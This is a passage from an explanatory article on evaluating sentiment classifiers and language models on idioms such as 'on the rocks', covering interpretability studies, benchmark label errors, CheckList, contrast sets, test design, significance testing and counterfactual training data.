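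RoBERTa mistook literal uses for idiomatic ones slightly more often than the reverse. One of its most confident errors was labelling "He kicked the bucket lightly to move it aside" as idiomatic, although "lightly to move it aside" shows that the kick is literal. Another prediction counted as a confident error was for a sentence that begins "At first blush, the committee's reputation". IdiomX labels it literal, but the phrase means "at first glance" here, so the classifier was probably right. IdiomX has nearly 200,000 examples, so checking every label by hand would be very expensive.

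### A tug-of-war inside the model

*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Huang et al., 2025) examines why a model would represent the figurative meaning of "kick the bucket", to die, when the sentence is plainly about a real bucket. Huang and colleagues studied Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model whose internal values researchers can read and change. They repeated the central experiments on three other models with up to 8 billion parameters and found similar patterns.

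One study took 245 English idioms that people had rated as plausible when read literally, and put each into an unfinished sentence such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". The model's next word shows how it read the idiom. "Old" or "sick" fits a man who is dying, while "angry" or "mad" fits someone kicking a container.

To find such words for every idiom, the researchers used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. It wrote a figurative paraphrase, "He would die because he was so", and a literal one, "He would kick the container because he was so". They compared the scores that this model gave every possible next word after the two paraphrases. The 20 words that most favoured the figurative paraphrase became the figurative set, and the 20 that most favoured the literal one became the literal set. For any sentence s, two sums then measure how the small model reads it:

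F(s) = sum of the probabilities of the 20 figurative words after s

L(s) = sum of the probabilities of the 20 literal words after s

Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers, numbered from 0. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other words, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each word's vector separately. In a "knockout", the researchers replaced one part's output, only at the idiom's words, with its average over all the idiom sentences. This removes whatever was specific to that idiom from the part's output. If F then falls, the part was contributing to the figurative reading.

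Most of this processing happened in the first four layers. From layer 4 onwards, knockouts at the idiom's words had almost no effect. Knocking out the attention part of layer 1 lowered F by 0.30 and raised L by 0.16, so this part normally supports the figurative reading and suppresses the literal one. The same knockout had much less effect on the two paraphrases, which suggests that layer 1 has a special role for idioms and isn't simply needed for every sentence.

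In a second experiment, the researchers worked in the other direction, copying the output of the early MLPs and of 20 attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention parts, from the idiom sentence into the sentence about kicking a container. F rose by 0.17 on average and L fell by 0.29, so the predictions moved towards words that fit a dying man. Copying randomly chosen parts changed almost nothing. The effect varied widely between idioms, with standard deviations of 0.49 and 0.58.

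The literal reading persists despite this because information about the idiom reaches the end of the sentence by two routes. One passes through "because", the word right after the idiom. From about layer 4, the model's vector for "because" is more similar to the figurative paraphrase than to the literal one. The other route goes directly from the idiom's words to the final prediction.

Oh and colleagues isolated the direct route by overwriting the idiom's words with the internal values from a paraphrase and then restoring "because" to its original state. L fell by up to 0.25 when they used the figurative paraphrase, which removes the literal information from the direct route. F fell by at most 0.10 when they used the literal paraphrase, which removes the figurative information. The direct route therefore carries mainly the literal reading, while the route through "because" favours the figurative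 one.

The experiments with a preceding sentence are the most relevant to the errors on literal uses. For example, "The vending machine ate his coins" makes a literal kick likely. After literal contexts like this, knocking out the MLP of layer 1 still lowered F by 0.33, so the model was retrieving the figurative meaning, though less strongly than after a figurative context, where F fell by up to 0.62. Knocking out the attention parts of layers 3 to 7 raised F and lowered L, so those parts favoured the literal reading.

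The figurative meaning thus appears early even when it is wrong, and the context has to suppress it. Models like GPT-5.2 may misread a literal use when this suppression is too weak. This is a guess, because Oh and colleagues studied only idioms for which the context had moved the predictions in the right direction. They also point out that knockouts can put a model into states that never occur in normal use.

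Word order could matter for a sentiment test. These models process text from left to right, so words that come after an idiom can't change the idiom's own vectors. In "the seals lay on the rocks", the clue that the phrase is literal comes first, but in "on the rocks lay forty seals", the correction has to come from the vectors of the later words. The experiments always put the helpful context first, so they don't show how well a late correction works.

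### Wrong answers in the answer key

Researchers have tested systems on ambiguous single words for much longer than on idioms. In word sense disambiguation, a system gets a sentence with a marked word and must pick the right sense from a dictionary's list, usually WordNet's. For years, the best systems scored between 79% and 83% on the standard English test. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) argues that faulty labels now limit the measurement more than the models do.

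The researchers started from 4,917 test items whose labels other researchers had already corrected in 2022. Eight versions of GPT-5.5 answered every item, and for 363 items at least six of the eight answers differed from the label. Three professional lexicographers then chose a sense for each of these 363 items, working independently and without seeing the old label. The researchers relabeled 211 items because at least two lexicographers agreed on a different sense. They removed another 56, either because at least two lexicographers found no suitable answer (27) or because all three disagreed (29).

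One correction changed the label for "the past week" from the WordNet sense for seven days starting on a Sunday to the sense for any seven consecutive days.

Philippov and colleagues then scored each system's unchanged answers against the successive sets of labels. All the columns cover the same 4,861 items:

| System | Original labels | Labels corrected in 2022 | Labels corrected in 2026 | 2026 labels, broader senses |
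|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% | 98.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% | 98.6% |
| ConSeC, a specialised system from 2021 | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% | 93.9% |
| Always the most common sense | 58.9% | 61.3% | 61.6% | 76.6% |

GPT-5.5 had an error rate of 8.2% under the 2022 labels. Correcting fewer than 5% of those labels cut the rate by 3.8 points, nearly half. ConSeC improved by only 0.7 points with the same corrections, so the gap between the two systems is wider than it appeared under the 2022 labels.

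The last column shows error rates after closely related WordNet senses are merged. Merging lowers GPT-5.5's error rate from 4.4% to 1.3%, so about 70% of its errors were confusions between such senses. Experts struggle with these distinctions too. The lexicographers' agreement on the reviewed items was only 0.537 (Fleiss' kappa).

Philippov and colleagues acknowledge that the corrections have a built-in bias. A label that GPT-5.5 and the earlier annotators both got wrong never reached the lexicographers, so the review mostly found errors that had counted against GPT-5.5. Claude Fable 5 came out after the selection and still gained 3.3 points, so the benefit isn't limited to GPT-5.5, although strong models may well share some mistakes. The review software also highlighted senses that the earlier annotators or the models had identified as plausible, which could have influenced the lexicographers.

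The broader senses in the table come from Glite, a company that builds a dictionary for language learners and employs most of the researchers. Accuracy also improved with three public groupings of senses, but by less. On the reviewed items that stayed in the test, top-model accuracy was about 66% with fine senses, 78% to 81% with the public groupings, and 87.5% with Glite's.

A score of 95.6% is also less impressive for rare senses than it seems, because always choosing the most common sense gets 61.6% of the items right. The main version of the question lists the possible senses in order of frequency, with definitions and examples, but a sentiment classifier is not given such a list. If a slang sense is missing from WordNet, no answer on the list can be correct.

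Many of the problems with sense labels wouldn't affect a sentiment test. For example, whether "week" means one that starts on a Sunday doesn't change how favourable a review is. A sentiment test needs labels only for distinctions that can change the polarity, and the results for broader senses suggest that people agree more readily on coarse distinctions. Those labels still have to be very accurate. If 8 of 200 sentences have the wrong sense label, a model that reads every word correctly scores 96%, and one that scores 97% must have agreed with at least two of the wrong labels. Using a strong model to find doubtful labels saves work, but it misses wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes.

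### The same sense, or two different ones?

A tester doesn't need a list of a word's senses to ask whether it means the same thing in two sentences, a task called Word-in-Context (WiC). *WiC is Not WSD* (Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) compared this task with ordinary word sense disambiguation (WSD), using six open models and 20 words such as "bank", "club" and "spring".

The words have 53 broad senses in total. When the models had the list of senses and explained their reasoning, they named the right sense in 92.7% of single sentences on average, but judged only 84.9% of sentence pairs correctly. Accuracy on pairs fell to 78.5% without the list, and to 74.9% when the models also didn't explain their reasoning.

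Zhou and colleagues conclude that comparing two uses of a word is harder than naming its sense. But part of the gap between 92.7% for naming and 84.9% for comparing arises because a pair gives a model two chances to misread the word. When the models named the sense in each sentence separately and a program compared the two answers, the average was 89.1%, so about half of the gap remained.

Most of the other half comes from the small Mistral model, which improved from 61.5% to 82.3% when it named the senses first. The other five gained less than one point on average, and the large Llama 3 model got slightly worse. So when given a list of senses, most of these models compared two uses about as well as their ability to name senses would predict.

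The missing list is the bigger problem, because without one it is unclear how similar two uses must be to count as having "the same meaning". For example, the data set treats two uses of "club" as the same because both refer to an organised group. The model distinguished a sporting or social club from a body that makes administrative decisions and answered "different". Such answers were common. Without a list or an explanation, the models recognised 94% of the pairs with different senses but only 56% of those with the same sense.

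Annotators examined the model's supposed errors to see how many were real mistakes. On a second data set, which uses WordNet's finer senses, they judged the model right in 76 of 140 cases and found that it had misidentified a sense in 19. On the 20 words with broad senses, they judged it right in 39 of 120 cases and found a misidentified sense in 54.

These judgments are somewhat generous to the models. The annotators gave their own answer first but read the model's explanation before deciding whether the model was right, and a fluent explanation can be persuasive. A single person judged most of the cases. The sample also contained only pairs on which the model disagreed with the label, so it couldn't reveal pairs on which both gave the same wrong answer.

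Suppose a tester wants to know why a model mislabelled "the drummer is sick", and asks it whether "sick" means the same here as in "the drummer is sick with flu". If the word's meaning differs in half of all such pairs, and the model has the error rates that Zhou and colleagues measured without a list, its answer is correct 68% of the time when it says "different" and 90% of the time when it says "the same". Asking what "sick" means in each sentence would be more informative, but even a correct answer may not explain the sentiment label, because the question directs the model to a word it may have ignored when it classified the whole text.

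## Building and scoring a test set

Li and colleagues never tested their "on the rocks" example, and the later idiom studies tested other things. A few dozen sentences are enough to find out whether a particular classifier makes the predicted mistake, provided that the labels are sound and the test includes the right controls. Most of the method comes from two 2020 designs, CheckList and contrast sets.

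### CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, took the idea for CheckList from software engineering, where programmers test each function of a program separately. The tester lists the abilities a classifier needs, such as handling negation, and writes up to three types of test for each:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of short, easy sentences with known labels, such as "The food is not poor."
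- An invariance test keeps the correct label the same, for example by swapping one city for another.
- A directional expectation test makes a change with a predictable effect. If someone adds "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline, the sentiment score should not go up.

Many of the sentences come from templates. A template with slots for a negation, a positive verb and a thing produces "I didn't love the food" and hundreds of similar sentences.

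Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold in November 2019, along with BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on the Stanford treebank. The table gives the share of test sentences that each system got wrong:

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly positive or negative ("I despised that aircraft") | 4.0% | 15.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
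| Neutral ("The company is Australian") | 0.0% | 7.6% | 4.8% | 94.6% | 81.8% |
| Negated criticism ("The food is not poor") | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| Negation at the end ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't") | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |

BERT correctly labelled 91.5% of the treebank's validation sentences that contained a negation, yet it failed on 85% of the test sentences with the negation at the end. An ordinary test set would not have revealed this. The high failure rates on neutral sentences came from how the models were trained and scored. BERT and RoBERTa had trained only on positive and negative sentences, and the researchers counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds, which it rarely was.

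These systems are old, and the tests in the paper use plain words like "extraordinary" and "lousy", so the results are of little use for judging how classifiers handle idioms. The test types are still useful, but the directional type needs a stricter rule here. CheckList counts a failure only if the score moves the wrong way by more than 0.1. A classifier that gives "this band rocks" and "this band is on the rocks" the same score would therefore pass, even though that is the predicted error, so a tester should require the label to change.

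### Contrast sets

Template sentences don't sound much like reviews. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) starts from real test examples instead. Experts make small edits to each example that usually change the correct label, and the classifier passes a set only if it labels the original and every edited version correctly. The researchers call the share of sets passed "contrast consistency". When each set has two versions, this is the same as the both-right rate, the share of pairs with both labels right.

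For sentiment, three people spent about 70 hours editing IMDb film reviews and checking the results. On the 488 test pairs, BERT classified 93.8% of the originals and 84.2% of the edited versions correctly, and it got both reviews right in 77.8% of pairs. People who had not written the edits scored 94.3% on a sample of originals and 93.9% on edited versions, so the edits hadn't made the reviews harder for humans to classify.

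With those two accuracies, BERT must have labeled both versions correctly in at least 93.8 + 84.2 − 100 = 78.0% of pairs, and the rate is that low only if it never got both wrong. The published rate is slightly below this minimum, perhaps because the figures don't cover exactly the same reviews, but it implies that BERT almost never got both versions wrong. Since the two versions have opposite labels, BERT gave both the same label in nearly every pair it failed.

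In one review, the editors changed "extremely tolerant" to "extremely amused" and "felt quite sick by the end" to "felt quite happy by the end". If a classifier fails on this pair, the failure could come from either change, so a test of a single idiom needs smaller edits.

Gardner and colleagues advise against looking at a model's predictions while writing, because the examples then come to target that model's quirks, as the Melbourne pairs did in 2017. They also point out that contrast sets can reveal a fault but can't prove that a model has none, since nobody can write every sentence close to the original.

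### Writing the "on the rocks" sentences

Suppose a tester has the training data for a classifier of film and series reviews. The tester first counts the positive and negative training sentences with "rocks", and separately those with "on the rocks". A threshold of about 2 is enough for the z statistic from *Competency Problems*, because a tester who picks "rocks" before looking at the counts runs one test instead of 28,000.

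Reading the sentences also shows whether the lean comes from the verb of praise, a wrestler's name or something else, and fifty sentences take a few minutes. If "on the rocks" already occurs several times in complaints, the classifier has probably had a chance to learn it.

The next step is to list the readings of the phrase and write several sentences for each:

| Version | Example | Expected label |
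|---|---|---|
| Common use of "rocks" | "Two episodes in, this series rocks." | positive |
| Idiom, "in trouble" | "Two episodes in, this series is on the rocks." | negative |
| Paraphrase control | "Two episodes in, this series is in trouble." | negative |
| "Served with ice" | "The detective orders a whisky on the rocks." | neutral |
| Literal | "The second episode opens with seals lying on the rocks." | neutral |

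The top two rows form a minimal pair, and pairs like this make up the main test. The thing in trouble has to be the film or series under review, not a couple in the plot. Most of the sentences should contain no other opinion, since a word like "tedious" could produce the right label for the wrong reason. The sentences should also vary in length, subject and structure.

The paraphrase control keeps what the sentence claims and changes only the wording. If the classifier gets "in trouble" right and "on the rocks" wrong, the wording is the problem. If it gets both wrong, the cause is probably elsewhere in the sentence, such as a strong association between "series" and praise. Oh and colleagues used figurative and literal paraphrases for a similar purpose when they traced how a language model processes idioms.

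The control is weakened by the word "trouble", which is itself negative. A classifier could therefore fail on the idiom either because it treats "rocks" as praise or because it has never learned the phrase. A made-up word can help separate these causes. "This series is on the velms" has no correct label, but the probability of "positive" that the classifier gives it shows how it handles an unknown phrase. If "on the rocks" gets a clearly higher probability than several such made-up phrases, the word "rocks" is pushing the label towards praise.

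The ice and literal sentences test for the opposite error, where a classifier treats every "on the rocks" as a complaint. Almheiri and colleagues measured a preference for figurative readings, so this error is a realistic risk with current models. Some literal sentences should have the clue before the phrase and others after it, since a late clue may be harder to use.

A classifier with only two labels can't output "neutral", so the tester can add an opinion to the sentence, as in "A superb documentary about seals lying on the rocks". The tester can then compare the result with the one for the same sentence ending in "lying on the beach".

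A language model can draft all these sentences in seconds, but the drafts may be too easy. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) reports that accuracy was often higher on contrast sets written by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini than on the original test set. The paper suggests using machine-written examples to find a weak spot and then asking people to write more examples for it.

### Labelling them

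The writer of a sentence knows what it is supposed to mean, so other people should label it, and five is a reasonable number. Each labeller works alone and gets the sentences in shuffled order, without the other half of the pair, the writer's intended label or any model's prediction. The instructions are to label the writer's attitude to the film or series as positive, negative, neutral or "can't tell". The labellers say what "on the rocks" means in each sentence only after they have finished this, because that question draws attention to the phrase.

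Labellers will probably disagree somewhat even on the main example. "Two episodes in, this series is on the rocks" could be a criticism of the series or a neutral report about its ratings. The tester should set a rule before scoring, such as requiring at least four of the five labellers to agree. If six of the 46 pairs contain a disputed sentence, the main score covers the other 40, and the tester reports the six separately. Deleting them without mention would make the phrase look less ambiguous than it is.

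Even a small test needs this much care, because invalid synonyms and faulty sense labels distorted the results of much larger tests. With 40 pairs, each wrong label changes the accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

### Scoring 40 pairs

Here is an invented result for the 40 pairs:

| | Idiom right | Idiom wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Common use right | 23 | 15 |
| Common use wrong | 1 | 1 |

The classifier labels 38 of the 40 common uses correctly (95%) but only 24 of the 40 idiomatic ones (60%). These two accuracies are the simplest summary of the results, and they show that most of the errors are on idiomatic uses.

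The break rate is (15 + 1)/40 = 40%. It is the share of pairs in which the classifier labels one sentence correctly and the other incorrectly. It doesn't distinguish failures on idioms from failures on common uses, so a classifier that failed on 15 common uses and one idiom would also get 40%. Dividing by the 80 sentences instead, the method used for the contest's published figures, would give 20%.

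The both-right rate, 23/40 = 57.5% of pairs, measures how often the classifier handles both uses of the word. It is harder to interpret as evidence of a cause, because it depends heavily on overall accuracy. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, worked out the limits that accuracy places on it. If a classifier labels *a* of the 2*n* sentences in *n* pairs correctly, and *a* is larger than *n*, the number of pairs with both labels right is at least *a* − *n* and at most *a*/2, rounded down. In the example, *a* is 62 and *n* is 40, so the number must be between 22 and 31, and the actual result of 23 is one above the minimum.

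That sounds bad, but most ways of distributing the errors give a result in the lower part of this range. Johnson and Marasović count the ways of getting exactly c pairs right:

P(c | a) = C(n, c) · C(n − c, a − 2c) · 2^(a − 2c) / C(2n, a)

C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c items from n. The probabilities for 22 and 23 add up to 36%, which is the classifier's relative consistency. If the 18 errors fell at random among the 80 sentences, the classifier would get 23 or fewer pairs completely right 36% of the time, so its both-right rate is unremarkable for this accuracy.

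But 16 of the 18 errors are on idiomatic sentences, so they are far from random. Relative consistency doesn't reflect this pattern because it is calculated as if all sentences were equally difficult, a simplification Johnson and Marasović acknowledge.

The exact McNemar test is designed for this kind of imbalance. It ignores the 24 pairs with two right or two wrong labels and looks at the 16 breaks. If the idiom were no harder than the common use, each break would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 1, in either direction, is

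p = 2 · (16 + 1)/2^16 = 0.0005

so chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

With 40 pairs, the test can detect only large gaps. If six pairs differ in one direction and none in the other, p = 0.03, but with five and none, p = 0.06. A difference of less than 15 percentage points therefore can't reach the usual 5% significance level. *evalci* (2026), a paper about a software library for comparing evaluations, cites an earlier finding that test sets of standard size are too small for many of the effects that papers report as significant.

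Suppose the classifier labels 36 of the 40 paraphrase controls correctly (90%). Changing "on the rocks" to "in trouble" raises accuracy from 60% to 90%, so the wording accounts for 30 of the 35 points between the idiom and the common use. The remaining five points represent only two sentences and could easily be due to chance.

The statistical significance of the 30-point difference depends on which sentences improved. If the classifier gets the control right wherever it got the idiomatic version right, there are 12 improvements and no losses, and p is again 0.0005. In the least favourable case, there are 16 improvements and four losses, and p is 0.012. A tester should therefore publish the results for each sentence as well as the percentages.

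### Why 40 sentences are not 40 idioms

The small p-value is evidence that this classifier has trouble with "on the rocks" in sentences like these, but not that it has trouble with idioms in general.

*Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) describes the mistake behind the broader claim, a mistake psychologists have known since the 1970s as the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Two experimenters might compare how well people handle nouns and verbs when there is in fact no difference. Each tests many people on a small set of nouns and verbs. One finds that nouns are significantly easier, and the other finds that verbs are. Both results can hold up for the words they chose, however many people they test. A few easy nouns will be easy for everyone, so the experimenters need to test more nouns to draw conclusions about nouns in general.

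Pairs that all use "on the rocks" test only one idiom, and a tester who chose "on a roll" instead might find no errors. Forty idioms with one pair each would be much better evidence about idioms in general than 40 pairs for one idiom, though they would provide little evidence about any single idiom.

A compromise would be ten idioms with four pairs each, but these give less information than 40 independent pairs. If the results for pairs with the same idiom have a correlation of 0.5, the usual correction divides 40 by 1 + (4 − 1) · 0.5 = 2.5, which leaves the equivalent of 16 independent pairs. To get a margin of error that accounts for this correlation, the tester can repeatedly draw ten idioms at random, with repeats allowed, keep all four pairs of each, and measure how much the result varies. *evalci* offers this method for any test items that share a source. *A Calibrated Instrument for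 Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses it for paraphrases of the same question, and mentions a study by Messing that found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

CheckList's templates raise the same problem. Two hundred sentences from one template are mostly one test repeated 200 times.

Testers who pick ten idioms that seem likely to cause errors will probably find errors. It would be fairer to draw idioms at random from those with a clear polarity in a lexicon like SLIDE. If testers check each idiom separately, they also need to correct for multiple tests, because a 5% significance threshold produces up to one false alarm on average among 20 idioms that cause no difficulty.

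### Testing a prompted language model

Many people now ask a general language model for sentiment labels. The test sentences and their labelling can stay the same, but three things change.

Testers usually don't know what data a model was trained on, so they can't count how often "rocks" occurs in praise. CheckList doesn't require that information because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. A tester can still show that the model makes errors on the idiom and that replacing the idiom with a paraphrase removes them, but can't trace the errors to a skew in the training data.

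The result also depends on the wording of the request. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 how many times "mango" appeared in a list of 15 fruits, and it answered correctly 61.2% of the time when the question came before the list and 88.6% when it came after. Each figure comes from 500 lists, so the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 4 points for the 61.2%. That is far too small to cover the difference, because the formula assumes that the choice of lists is the only source of variation. Replacing "mango" and "peach" with "airedale" and "aspidistra" also lowered accuracy on lists of 20 from 48.2% to 29.6%, though the counting task was the same.

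GPT-4 is several generations old, and counting fruit is a different task from sentiment analysis, so a current model's answers may vary much less with the wording of the request. Testing is the only way to find out, so a tester should run all the sentences with several wordings, include "neutral" as an option in each, and report the range of results. Answers about the same sentence are not independent evidence, so the tester should average them before running any significance test.

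*Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) applied CheckList-style changes to sentiment prompts for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o passed 84–88% of the altered inputs, depending on the type of change, and Gemini passed 74–90%. With one example, GPT-4o's range stayed the same and Gemini's rose to 78–92%. The error counts imply 50 inputs per type, so GPT-4o's best and worst results differ by only two answers, and an observed 84% is compatible with a true rate from about 71% to 92%. The results therefore give little basis for ranking which types of change GPT-4o handles worst.

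Finally, a model may have been trained on a published test. Ball and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-4 was trained on text containing the marker string from BIG-bench, a large public collection of test tasks. The Stanford treebank, the 2017 contest pairs and the IMDb contrast sets are also public. Testers can avoid this problem by writing new sentences and keeping them private until the test is over. It is still useful to run a published test alongside the new one. If the two are about equally difficult, a much higher score on the published sentences would suggest that the model has memorized them.

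### Training on edited pairs

If a classifier fails such a test, the obvious remedy is to train it on similar pairs. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, tried this with film reviews. They paid online workers 65 cents per review to reverse the sentiment of IMDb reviews without unnecessary changes, which took about five minutes each. The researchers read every result and rejected about 2%. That left 1,707 edited reviews for training and 488 for testing. The gains were large for some classifiers:

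| Training reviews | Naive Bayes, originals | Naive Bayes, edited | BERT, originals | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 74.9% | 47.3% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 3,400 originals | 82.4% | 48.2% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 originals and their edited versions | 86.1% | 91.2% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 19,000 originals | 84.3% | 42.8% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 originals and 1,700 edited | 85.2% | 48.4% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

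Training on pairs of original and edited reviews raised Naive Bayes from chance to 91% accuracy on edited reviews. The weights of words that the editors left alone, such as "horror" and "romantic", cancelled out across the pairs. When 19,000 ordinary reviews outnumbered the edited ones in the training data, Naive Bayes lost nearly all of this benefit, but BERT kept it.

Training on edited reviews predictably improved scores on edited reviews, but it also usually improved scores on other kinds of text. A BERT model trained on pairs did better than one trained on the same number of unedited reviews, scoring 85.1% against 80.0% on Amazon reviews, 82.9% against 79.3% on tweets and 89.4% against 85.3% on Yelp reviews. Across all five types of classifier and all three sources, training on pairs gave higher scores in all but one case.

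Later studies were less encouraging, at least for other tasks. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that, for logical inference between sentences, training on edited examples helped no more than training on the same number of ordinary ones, and sometimes made models less robust. The paper still recommends edited examples for testing.

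Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. Editors change only some of the words that matter, and a model trained on their pairs learns to ignore the rest. For example, a RoBERTa model trained on inference examples with inserted words scored 79.3% on new insertions, against 74.9% for a model trained on ordinary data. On examples with an edited negation, the first model scored 55.0% and the second 69.3%. Models trained on a wider variety of edits did better on a different inference data set.

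Joshi and He's evidence comes from inference and question answering, and edits seem to help more with sentiment. *CREST* (2023) found that human edits of IMDb reviews improved accuracy on every outside data set tested. A small number of machine-written edits that passed a validity check helped even more, but accuracy began to fall when there were many. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), looser rewrites of reviews worked better than minimal edits, which fits Joshi and He's argument for variety. In *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which deals with opinions about particular features of a product or service, validated edits raised accuracy on edited pairs from 62.8% to 74.6%, but ordinary accuracy only from 87.2% to 88.4%. Edits made with a word list raised accuracy on edited pairs to just 64.1% and slightly lowered ordinary accuracy.

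The problem Joshi and He warn about is easy to reproduce with "on the rocks" and Naive Bayes. If the only difference within every training pair is "rocks" versus "is on the rocks", the weights of all other words cancel out, so the classifier learns the idiom but no longer counts "tedious" as negative. Mixing the pairs with ordinary reviews prevents this, although the last row of Kaushik and colleagues' table shows that too many ordinary reviews can outweigh the pairs.

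A classifier that has trained on "on the rocks" also needs a different test. If its accuracy on new sentences with the phrase rises from 60% to 90%, it has learned that phrase, but not necessarily anything about idioms in general. To check for that, the tester has to keep some idioms out of the training data entirely and test on those. The sentences about whisky and seals belong in the new test too.
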